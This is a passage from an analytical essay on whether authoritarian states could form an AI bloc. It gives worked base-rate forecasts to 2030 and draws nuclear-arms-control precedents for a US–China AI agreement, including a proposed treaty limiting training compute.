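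Others have described how far the democracies are from such a coalition. An article in War on the Rocks complains that Britain and Australia, America's partners in the AUKUS security pact, lack the access to American AI infrastructure that American companies get under Genesis, a US government programme for AI in science. Leicht, in *The Moonshot*, favours a coalition of liberal democracies but admits that it would be hard to hold together. Europe, for instance, has money and industry but no frontier lab and too little computing power to train a frontier model.

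### What surveys of experts add

The case for an authoritarian bloc draws mostly on diplomacy and war. CSIS's *A World of Blocs* compares the present with the years after 1945, when two authoritarian powers, the Soviet Union and China, also faced a coalition made up largely of democracies. The comparison is a poor guide to how long a bloc will last, because the two countries broke with each other after about ten years. CSIS acknowledges that sceptics doubt the depth of today's partnership too.

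The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, surveys specialists every year about the next decade. Its *Global Foresight 2025* (2025) reports the views of 357 strategists and foresight practitioners from its own networks and includes a chapter on China, Russia, Iran and North Korea as an "axis". In the survey results, *Welcome to 2035*, 40% of respondents expected a world war by 2035. The survey defined a world war as a war among great powers on several fronts. The share was again 40% in *Welcome to 2036* (2026), which reports a survey from autumn 2025.

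This question allows a rough check on the panel's judgement. A 40% chance of world war over ten years, spread evenly, is about 5% a year. The usual count of two world wars since 1815 gives about 1% a year, or roughly 9% per decade. The respondents may have good reasons to think the present is four times as dangerous as average. But the share of a panel that answers yes can differ greatly from the probability its members would give. If every member put the chance at 45%, nobody would answer yes, and at 55% everybody would. This also applies to surveys asking whether the four states will become allies. A panel drawn from one think tank's contacts may also share that think tank's worries.

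The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* reports a survey of more than 350 experts, which avoided the yes-or-no problem by using a scale from zero to 100. Over 80% of the experts expected little coherence in AI governance by 2035, which is consistent with two rival blocs but also with dozens of countries each taking its own approach.

### How earlier alliance forecasts turned out

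In August 1960, weeks after Moscow began recalling its experts from China, a US National Intelligence Estimate judged that the forces holding the two countries together would remain stronger than those dividing them. Its analysts knew about the quarrel but reasoned, sensibly, that both governments would lose by an open break. But a small group of CIA researchers who had been comparing Soviet and Chinese statements found the dispute serious. Donald Zagoria, who had worked on the subject at the CIA, set out the evidence in a 1962 book based largely on what the two parties had published.

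Some officials went on doubting the Sino-Soviet split for years. Anatoliy Golitsyn, a Soviet intelligence officer who defected in December 1961, said it was staged to deceive the West, and James Angleton, the CIA's head of counterintelligence, took him seriously. Someone who believes a quarrel is staged will see each new insult as part of the deception, so further evidence of hostility cannot change their forecast.

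Whether the 1960 estimate was wrong depends on the test used, and the estimate did not specify one. The Sino-Soviet treaty was still in force in 1965, but Soviet experts had not returned to Chinese factories. The estimate also gave no probability. After a 1951 estimate called an attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility", Sherman Kent, who ran the office that produced these estimates for most of the 1950s and 1960s, asked the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase what odds they had in mind. Their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

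Forecasts of NATO's end erred in the opposite direction. John Mearsheimer, a political scientist, argued in 1990 that the Soviet threat had held NATO together and that the alliance might disintegrate without it. Kenneth Waltz, an international relations theorist, wrote in 1993 that "NATO's days are not numbered, but its years are." NATO had 16 members in 1990 and 32 by 2024. Waltz's forecast cannot be proved wrong because he named no date, but planning for a Europe without NATO in the 2000s would have been a mistake.

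Their theory was reasonable, since Leeds and Savun's data also weakly suggest that alliances are more likely to end early when an outside threat fades. But even if a fading threat raises the yearly chance of an early ending to about 7.5%, as these data imply, an alliance still has a 46% chance of avoiding one for ten years. Waltz later argued that the United States kept NATO alive because it gave Washington influence in Europe. The political scientist Celeste Wallander credited NATO's staff, planning and shared procedures, which members could use for new tasks. Both explanations suggest that forecasters should ask what a partnership does for its members besides opposing an enemy.

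The closest precedent for a forecast of an AI bloc is a 2019 report by Samuel Bendett and Elsa Kania for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute on a new high-tech partnership between China and Russia. They described growing cooperation in telecommunications, AI, robotics and biotechnology, but also obstacles, including Russian worries about intellectual property and about becoming the junior partner.

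Seven years later, Bendett and Kania's forecast looks right in direction but mixed in content. Russia relies far more on Chinese technology than it did in 2019, but mainly because the war in Ukraine cut it off from Western suppliers, and joint invention has grown less than that reliance. Huawei, one of the report's main examples of a Chinese company investing in Russia, scaled back its business there after the 2022 invasion, when it risked further Western sanctions. The report contains few claims precise enough to score, so both admirers and critics can find support in it.

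### A worked forecast to the end of 2030

The author made the following forecast in December 2026 as an illustration. Each question has a deadline of 31 December 2030 and a test that outsiders can apply. The forecast starts with how often each event happened in comparable past cases and adjusts that base rate for stated reasons. The ranges are judgements, and other people could reasonably choose different cases.

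**Will the 2001 China–Russia treaty be in force?** Friendship treaties are a better comparison for this treaty than defence pacts. Between 1971 and 1981 the Soviet Union signed friendship treaties with about a dozen states in Asia, Africa and the Middle East. Egypt renounced its treaty in 1976 and Somalia in 1977, after each had turned away from Moscow. Those two renunciations in about 150 treaty-years up to 1991 give a rate of 1.3% a year. That rate implies a 95% chance that a treaty lasts four years.

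The China–Russia treaty should do better than that. *China and Russia to expand cooperation, inject greater stability and confidence* (Global Times, 2026) reports that Xi and Putin agreed in May 2026 to extend it. If the new term is five years, like the one agreed in 2021, the treaty will run to early 2032, and ending it before 2031 would take a deliberate act. It also requires little of either side. Sun Zhuangzhi, a Chinese scholar quoted by Xinhua, counts the refusal to form an alliance among its lasting provisions. Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, wrote that the treaty had "successfully withstood the test of time", according to Wang (2026), in *China, Russia pioneer new major-country relations model, expert says*. The Sino-Soviet treaty outlasted a border war, so the author's range for the China–Russia treaty's survival is 96–99%.

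**Will the World AI Cooperation Organization be operating?** It counts as operating if it has a working secretariat and its members met during 2030. The political scientist Julia Gray studied international economic organisations and classed about a tenth as dead, more than a third as "zombies" that exist but achieve little, and about half as alive. A zombie could pass this test, so the starting estimate is 90%, roughly the share that were not dead.

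A new organisation can disappear quickly. The Global Partnership on AI, which mainly Western governments launched in 2020, merged its work into the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, in 2024. But China has more at stake in WAICO than any one government had in that partnership. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) gives WAICO's headquarters as Shanghai, and a host that wants an organisation to exist can keep it open almost alone. The range for WAICO's survival is 90–97%. For the harder test of whether members other than China pay for a joint project with a published budget, something like 40–65% seems fairer.

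**Will China openly supply Russia with large numbers of AI chips?** "Large" means at least 50,000 AI processors in a year, about 8% of the Ascend 910C chips that Huawei reportedly planned to make in 2026. "Openly" means that the seller or the Chinese government confirms the sales, or that official trade data identify them. There is no good set of comparable cases, but the nearest is China's refusal to openly supply Russia with major weapons since the invasion of Ukraine, a record of almost five years. If that policy had a 5% chance of changing each year, it would last five years 77% of the time, so the record is consistent with that rate. It is also consistent with 1% or 10%. At 5% a year, the chance over four years is 19%.

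AI chips differ from weapons in ways that both raise and lower the estimate. Open sales are more likely because China can call the chips civilian and Huawei has less to lose from American sanctions than most companies. They are less likely because China is short of chips and its banks and exporters have much to lose, whereas Iran and North Korea, which both eventually admitted some of their help to Russia, were already under heavy sanctions. A peace settlement in Ukraine could make open sales less risky for Beijing, but it would also reduce Russia's need for Chinese support. The estimate for open sales is 10–25%, and secret or indirect sales on this scale are more likely.

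**Will China share unreleased frontier weights?** The answer is yes if reliable public evidence shows that a Chinese developer has given Russia, Iran or North Korea the weights of a model that it has withheld from the public and that outperforms every open-weight model. Kroenig's cases of sensitive nuclear assistance are a useful comparison because they also involve a supplier's most closely guarded technology. There were about 13 in fifty years. If ten states could have supplied such help in an average year and twenty would have wanted it, there were 200 possible pairs, and the rate for any one pair was about 0.13% a year. For China's three pairs over four years, the chance is about 1.6%. Friendly pairs must be more likely than average to share such technology, and multiplying by five to account for this gives 8%.

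Several things lower that figure. A recipient can download free models that are nearly as good, so it would gain less than a state that received a bomb design. A partner might also leak the weights, as Pakistan's Khan network leaked Chinese bomb plans, and much of the sharing would stay secret. But weights cost almost nothing to copy and lose value quickly, which raises the figure. The range is 1–6%, and the multiplier of five is the weakest part of the calculation.

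| Question for the end of 2030 | Starting rate | Author's range | News that would raise it | News that would lower it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China–Russia treaty in force | 95% | 96–99% | A published extension into the 2030s | Formal notice of withdrawal, or fighting on the border |
| WAICO operating | 90% | 90–97% | A staffed secretariat and agreed budget in 2027 | Too few ratifications, or no meeting of members |
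| China openly supplying Russia with large numbers of AI chips | 19% | 10–25% | An end to China's chip shortage, or a Russian data centre that advertises Chinese processors | New sanctions on Chinese banks, or a deal with Washington that restricts such sales |
| China sharing unreleased frontier weights | 8% | 1–6% | A funded joint laboratory, or a Russian model far beyond Russia's own resources | Chinese export rules for weights, or a leak through a foreign partner |

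The answers to the last two questions are linked. If chip sales have a 17% chance and a transfer of weights has a 3% chance, multiplying them gives a 0.5% chance of both. But a China willing to share its best weights would probably be willing to sell chips too. If the chance of open chip sales rose to 50% in that case, the joint chance would be 1.5%. A detailed scenario that includes both, however convincing, is still less likely than either event alone.

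### Scoring a forecast

The Brier score, which the weather forecaster Glenn Brier introduced in 1950, measures how close forecast probabilities come to what happened. For a yes-or-no question, the common version is (f − o)², where f is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Zero is a perfect score, 1 is the worst, and a forecaster who always says 50% gets 0.25. Brier's original formula adds the squared errors for both outcomes, which doubles these numbers.

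Suppose one forecaster gives the four questions probabilities of 97%, 93%, 17% and 3%, all within the author's ranges. A second forecaster, who believes in an AI bloc, gives 99%, 97%, 60% and 30%. If the treaty and the organisation last, and China shares neither chips nor weights, the first forecaster's errors are 0.03, 0.07, 0.17 and 0.03, and their squares average about 0.009. The second forecaster's average is 0.113, mainly because the 60% forecast on chips has a squared error of 0.36.

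If China openly sells the chips, the first forecaster's average rises to 0.174 and the believer's falls to 0.063. One event can reverse the ranking, so four questions are far too few to show who forecasts better. The two forecasters also give nearly the same answers to the treaty and WAICO questions, so those questions barely separate them. A forecaster could get an impressive average by answering dozens of questions like those.

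Forecasters get the best (lowest) expected score by reporting the probability they believe. A forecaster who believes the chance of chip sales is 17% has an expected score of about 0.141 if they report 17%. Reporting zero would raise it to 0.17, and reporting 50% would raise it to 0.25. Vague forecasts like those of 1960 and 1993 cannot be scored this way.

### Common errors in forecasting blocs

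The Soviet Union never delivered the sample bomb it had promised China, yet some forecasters see a long list of agreements and assume that technology will follow. The four questions separate signed agreements from technology transfers, and the author's estimates for the two agreements are many times higher than those for the transfers.

Relying on famous break-ups is another error, because it inflates the estimated rate of hostile breaks. The partnerships between the Soviet Union and China, Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union, and China and Albania lasted about 29 years in total and all ended in hostile breaks, a rate of about 10% a year. Adding the less dramatic partnerships of China with Pakistan, North Korea with Iran and with Pakistan, and the Soviet bloc's computer makers brings the total to roughly 183 years, still with three breaks, or 1.6% a year. The first rate gives a partnership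 about a 65% chance of lasting four years without a hostile break, and the second about 94%. Neither list is a fair sample, so the true rate probably lies between the two.

Many forecasts also treat China, Russia, Iran and North Korea as a single actor. Chivvis and Keating found that the four largely pose threats "independent of one another", and a forecast for one pair is weak evidence about another. North Korea has sent soldiers to fight for Russia, but Russia did not fight for Iran in 2025 or 2026. An alliance of all four would need each government to agree. If each independently had a 60% chance of signing, the chance of all four signing would be only 13%. In reality their decisions would influence each other, and if China signed, the others would be much more likely to sign. China also has the most trade with the West to lose by signing, so a forecaster should start with China's reasons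 for joining instead of averaging how keen the four governments are.

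## What shallow or deep blocs would mean for international AI agreements

If China is unlikely to give Russia, Iran or North Korea its best AI by 2030, it might be able to negotiate limits on AI with the United States without consulting them. Whether such a deal would hold depends on what those partners could do on their own. Washington and Moscow faced the same problem with nuclear weapons in the 1960s.

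### How rivals limited their own allies

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty in Moscow on 5 August 1963. It banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but allowed them underground because the parties could not agree on inspections. All three had years of test data, so the ban was hardest on newcomers. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 restricted newcomers more directly. Its nuclear members promised not to give anyone nuclear weapons or help others make them, and the other members promised not to acquire any.

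India tested a nuclear device in 1974 with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. In response, the main exporters of nuclear equipment, including the United States, the Soviet Union and France, began meeting in London to agree on conditions for their sales. They became the Nuclear Suppliers Group and published their rules in 1978.

*Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (Coe and Vaynman 2015) argues that the Non-Proliferation Treaty was collusion between the superpowers, though it is usually described as a bargain between states with the bomb and states without it. Each superpower wanted to stop the bomb from spreading, even to its own allies, but would have weakened its own side if it had held its allies back while the other did not. So each restrained its allies on condition that the other did too.

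West Germany's experience fits this argument. The United States had planned a NATO fleet with nuclear missiles and crews from several countries, partly to give West Germany a share in nuclear defence. The Soviet Union would not accept a treaty that allowed this, and the United States dropped the plan. In 1967 the West German chancellor, Kurt Georg Kiesinger, complained of "atomic complicity" between the two superpowers, and that August they submitted identical draft treaties in Geneva.

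Collusion explains less about why states joined if they already wanted the treaty. Ireland had campaigned for one since the late 1950s, and the UN General Assembly unanimously adopted its resolution in 1961. A small country with no plans to build nuclear weapons gains if its neighbours promise not to build them.

This kind of collusion depends on how quickly each side can detect cheating, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose each superpower gains 2 a year if its allies have the bomb and loses 3 a year if the other's allies do. If both arm their allies, each loses 1 a year, so both are better off if neither does. But each would do best by arming its allies while the other held back. If each values next year's payoffs at 90% of this year's, and both would arm their allies for good once one was caught cheating, then cheating is worthwhile only if it stays hidden for four years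 or more. An allied bomb programme needs large plants and usually a test, so the other side had a fair chance of noticing in time. A copied file of model weights might stay hidden indefinitely.

The collusion failed with states that neither superpower could control. China and France both refused to sign the test ban. France, which had tested its first bomb in 1960, kept testing in the atmosphere until 1974, and China tested there from 1964 to 1980. In July 1963 President Kennedy told his negotiator in Moscow, Averell Harriman, to find out whether Khrushchev would act against the Chinese programme or accept American action against it. Khrushchev wouldn't discuss it. He had already cut off aid to China, so he had little leverage left.

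China and France joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty only in 1992. Before then, China gave Pakistan a bomb design, which the treaty would have forbidden. France was easier to bring in. As a major exporter, it had a seat at the London meetings and a say in the export rules, even though it hadn't signed the treaty. In the late 1970s it backed out of selling Pakistan a plant for extracting plutonium.

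### If the blocs are shallow

In a shallow bloc, members sell each other finished goods but keep their best designs and engineers at home. The AI links between China and Russia look like this now. Beijing could accept limits without asking Moscow. It would give up little by promising not to share frontier models, because it is short of chips and a partner might leak the weights. Soviet leaders also had doubts about China by June 1959, when they cited test-ban talks with the West as their reason for not sending it the sample bomb.

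Because China gives up so little by making this promise, the promise is easy to believe but has little value, and American negotiators should not concede much in return.

China also cannot promise that its partners will restrain themselves. Nearly all of North Korea's trade is with China, yet North Korea tested a nuclear bomb in 2006 over Chinese objections and kept testing after China voted for UN sanctions. Russia depends on China much less than North Korea does, has its own AI developers, and has obtained American processors through India. If China shares little with Russia, it has little it can withdraw to put pressure on Russia.

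### If the blocs are deep

Members of a deep bloc would pool chips, unpublished weights and engineers, so China could easily evade limits that applied to it alone. Germany evaded the Treaty of Versailles in the 1920s by using secret bases in the Soviet Union, which had not signed the treaty. A Chinese company could similarly train a forbidden model in a Russian data centre. Chinese companies already rent computing power abroad, and the US Commerce Department moved in November 2026 to restrict the chips they can access that way, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

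If AI blocs are deep, an agreement would have to bind each bloc as a whole. The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, which NATO and Warsaw Pact members signed in November 1990, allowed each group 20,000 tanks and let its members divide them up. The Warsaw Pact dissolved in July 1991, before the treaty came into force. The Soviet successor states divided the Soviet quota among themselves in 1992, and the treaty survived, but Russia suspended its participation in 2007 and left in 2023.

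A treaty between two blocs is at risk if either breaks up. Leeds and Savun's data imply that an alliance has about a 62% chance of going ten years without ending early. If that held for two AI blocs and the two outcomes were independent, there would be a 38% chance that both were still intact after ten years. Negotiators could reduce this risk by giving each country its own limit from the start.

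Deep blocs could also make a deal easier if one state dominates them. The Soviet Union could guarantee that Poland and East Germany would comply because it had troops there. Beijing could not use troops, but partners that relied on it for chips, spare parts and repairs would have a strong reason to comply. They would have much less reason to if China had already given them its model weights and training code. Negotiators therefore need to know what kind of technology the members share as well as how much.

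### Open weights

Publishing a model undermines both kinds of deal. China's promise not to give Russia a model would not keep Russia from getting it if Alibaba put the same model online, and a limit on a whole bloc does not stop outsiders, or members, from downloading it. Publication is easy to see, so neither government could secretly break a rule against it. But in the example of the two superpowers, both complied because of the threat of retaliation, which could punish a release without getting the copies back.

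Washington and Beijing could agree that developers must test models before release and withhold the most dangerous ones. They would have to decide which models those are, and Chinese companies would lose one of their best ways to win foreign users. China has promised open-source AI to members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, so it would also have to explain the rule to them. A limit on only the strongest models would meet less resistance, but open models have trailed closed ones by less than a year, so the limit would need constant revision.

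### Where the talks stand

Washington and Beijing are already talking directly about AI. Their officials discussed it in Geneva in May 2024, but no second round followed under President Biden. In September 2026 they held what Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) calls the first AI dialogue within their trade consultations. Later that month, during Xi's state visit to Washington, the two governments agreed to set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a communication channel for AI incidents. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) put the next round in November.

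The United States and China left the details of their AI dialogue open. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it is unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. The White House said both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for all AI, but Xinhua's announcement called it artificial intelligence.

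The summit produced no major breakthroughs, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), but the two sides also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries. Wang Zichen, of a Beijing think tank, told reporters that the emphasis on working-level contacts looked like an attempt to make the relationship less dependent on the two leaders. The fate of the 2024 talks suggests reducing that dependence will take effort.

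It is unclear whether the November round took place. On 11 November The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that the two countries would use a dialogue in Shenzhen to share testing methods and create a direct alert channel. Trump and Xi met there on 19 November, and Xi called for coordination against AI's security risks, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). The next day the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's report of his account of the trip does not mention a separate session of the dialogue or any exchange of testing methods. The leaders' conversation may have replaced the session.

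The pledge on military AI is wider than the one Biden and Xi made in November 2024, which covered only decisions to use nuclear weapons. But *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither side has explained how the pledge will work. It also doesn't limit what either country may build or share, so it would be compatible with any kind of bloc.

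Talks between the United States and China don't show that their blocs are shallow, since the Soviet Union negotiated with the United States for decades while leading a deep bloc. The terms Beijing offers, such as a promise about exports to its partners, would be better evidence of how deep its bloc is.

The two governments also disagree about involving anyone else. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) quotes Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, as writing that "international dialogue cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". China's foreign ministry wants the United Nations to be the main channel for AI governance, according to Global Times' *China always participates in global AI governance with constructive, responsible attitude* (2026), though it is also willing to talk to Washington. China risks little by praising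 the UN while the United States blocks any strong UN role.

Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. Neither the United States nor China signed. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. On 23 November António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, called for a global framework within a year to manage AI risks, with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). By comparison, the Non-Proliferation Treaty took about seven years from the Irish resolution to signature, even though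 both superpowers supported it.

### A treaty led by the United States and China

The most ambitious proposal for a deal between the United States and China comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a California group that thinks superintelligence built with current methods would probably cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the two countries lead a coalition to stop AI from advancing towards superintelligence until it is safe to continue. They would be the first members of an executive council, which could later admit others. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will does not exist yet.

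The treaty would ban training a model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP (arithmetic operations) and require approval and monitoring for training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. It would also restrict research on better algorithms, which let developers get more out of the same computation. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s (Nvidia AI chips from 2022) outside monitored facilities.

The chip limit backs up the training limit. An H100 can do roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second in a common number format. The table assumes the chips work together and average half that speed.

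| Chips | Time to reach 10²² FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 weeks | 4 years |
| 1,000 | 6 hours | 3 weeks |
| 8,900 | 38 minutes | 2.6 days |

The last row gives the number of processors that an Indian company may have shipped to Russia in 2024. If they were as fast as H100s and Russia had linked them in one place, it could have done a forbidden training run in a long weekend. The treaty therefore could not leave Russia out. This does not mean Russia could have trained a frontier model, which also takes skill, data and far more than 10²⁴ FLOP.

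Scher and colleagues agree that a halt must cover every country. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only the United States and China stopped, they think the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. They expect the two powers to attract nearly all other states with security guarantees and access to AI for permitted uses, and to pressure the rest with sanctions.

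The nuclear record supports Scher and colleagues on how many states can join, since almost every country eventually joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. But France and China took 24 years to join, and India, Israel and Pakistan never have, and all three built bombs. The world has so far lived with these few holdouts, but by Scher and colleagues' account it could not live with one that built an unsafe superintelligence. Their proposal therefore needs nearly every state to join in a fraction of the time the treaty took.

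Sanctions and threats would work worst against Russia, which has its own nuclear weapons and has kept fighting in Ukraine under heavy sanctions. The proposal includes disrupting forbidden projects if necessary, but it's hard to see China helping to do that to a Russian data centre. Khrushchev would not discuss acting against China even after falling out with it. Giving Russia a seat on the council, on the model of France in London, seems more promising. This would slow decisions, which is why Scher and colleagues want to limit the number of governments whose consent a change requires.

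Models that are already public are another difficulty. According to Scher and colleagues, training took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for DeepSeek-R1, from China, and 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. The treaty's ban would stop developers from building larger models, but people all over the world would still have these two, which are open-weight and already above the treaty's limit.

A shallow authoritarian bloc would help this proposal a good deal, because few of China's partners would be near the frontier when the ban began. The proposal's export controls on chips and chip-making equipment would also resemble the Nuclear Suppliers Group's rules, which limited allies' access without requiring much trust among the suppliers. If China had already helped Russia build a modern chip factory, tracking chips would be much harder.

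### Brokers between the blocs

Tran (2026), in *Brokerage in the Black Box*, puts more hope in "technological swing states" that work with both sides, and studies South Korea, Singapore and India. These countries can delay commitments to keep their options open, align with one power on some matters and the other on others, or translate between the two sets of rules. Tran argues that even a government with a large AI model's weights may be unable to explain the model's behavior, so governments rely on audits, certificates and disclosure. If Washington and Beijing cannot verify each other's claims, a capable third country that both respect could certify them.

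Something like this happened in the test-ban talks. In April 1962 eight non-aligned countries, including India, proposed that an international commission of scientists assess suspicious tremors. Both superpowers called the proposal a basis for negotiation but interpreted it differently. In the end, American, Soviet and British negotiators settled the treaty in Moscow in under two weeks, after leaving out underground tests, which had made inspection necessary. Pakistan had more success in 1971, when it passed messages between Washington and Beijing and arranged Henry Kissinger's secret trip to China. The two governments needed a go-between because neither had an embassy in the other's capital.

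The United States and China already have plenty of contact, so in a world of shallow blocs a broker would add little to their dialogue. Deep blocs would make brokers more useful, but each side would also press them harder to choose a side. Tran acknowledges that staying non-aligned is already getting harder, and G42 in the United Arab Emirates gave up its Chinese hardware to keep access to American chips.

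Access to both sides also lets a broker help people evade the rules. India is one of Tran's three cases, and an Indian company shipped the AI servers to Russia. The Indian government may have had no part in that, but a country that profits from ambiguity has less reason to police its exporters. Brokers are probably better suited to testing models than to verifying limits on training. Both sides might accept Singapore's laboratories for testing, while verifying training limits mainly requires inspectors to count chips. For those limits, South Korea matters more as a supplier than as a broker, since its companies make much of the fast memory that AI chips need.

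### Would splitting China from Russia help?

American negotiators might try to separate Russia and China before seeking an agreement, so that neither has a partner through which to evade limits, but the attempt could push them together. Western sanctions after 2014 led Russia to sell China some of its best weapons, and those after 2022 made it depend on Chinese components. In the sharing model, pressure on both countries raises B for each, because a partner is worth more against a common opponent.

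The Eisenhower administration used pressure to try to divide China and the Soviet Union. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles thought a hard line against China would lead it to ask Moscow for more than Moscow would give. That is roughly what happened in 1958 and 1959, but by then the Soviet Union had spent five years sending China reactors, missiles and bomb specialists. Timothy Crawford (2011), in *Preventing Enemy Coalitions*, found that attempts to divide opponents work best when they reward one of them. Any reward big enough to move Russia, such as a settlement on Ukraine that suited Moscow, would be a major concession by the United States, and Russia could take it and keep buying Chinese chips.

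An AI agreement between the United States and China does not require China to split from Russia. The superpowers of the 1960s restrained their allies without abandoning them, and the United States and China could do the same. The leaders of the United States, China and Russia can also talk together. On 19 November, Trump, Xi and Putin reached agreements on energy and nuclear risks at a meeting in China, despite their differences over Ukraine, Iran and trade, according to Scripps News' *Trump, Xi and Putin announce agreements after historic meeting in China* (2026).

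An agreement could still unintentionally divide China and Russia. In July 1963, while a Chinese delegation was in Moscow to discuss the quarrel between the two Communist parties, Soviet officials were negotiating the test ban there with the Americans and the British. Within days of the treaty's completion, the Chinese government publicly called it a fraud. If Beijing limited Russia's access to AI under a deal with Washington, Moscow could react in much the same way, and it would have even less reason to respect limits it had no part in writing.
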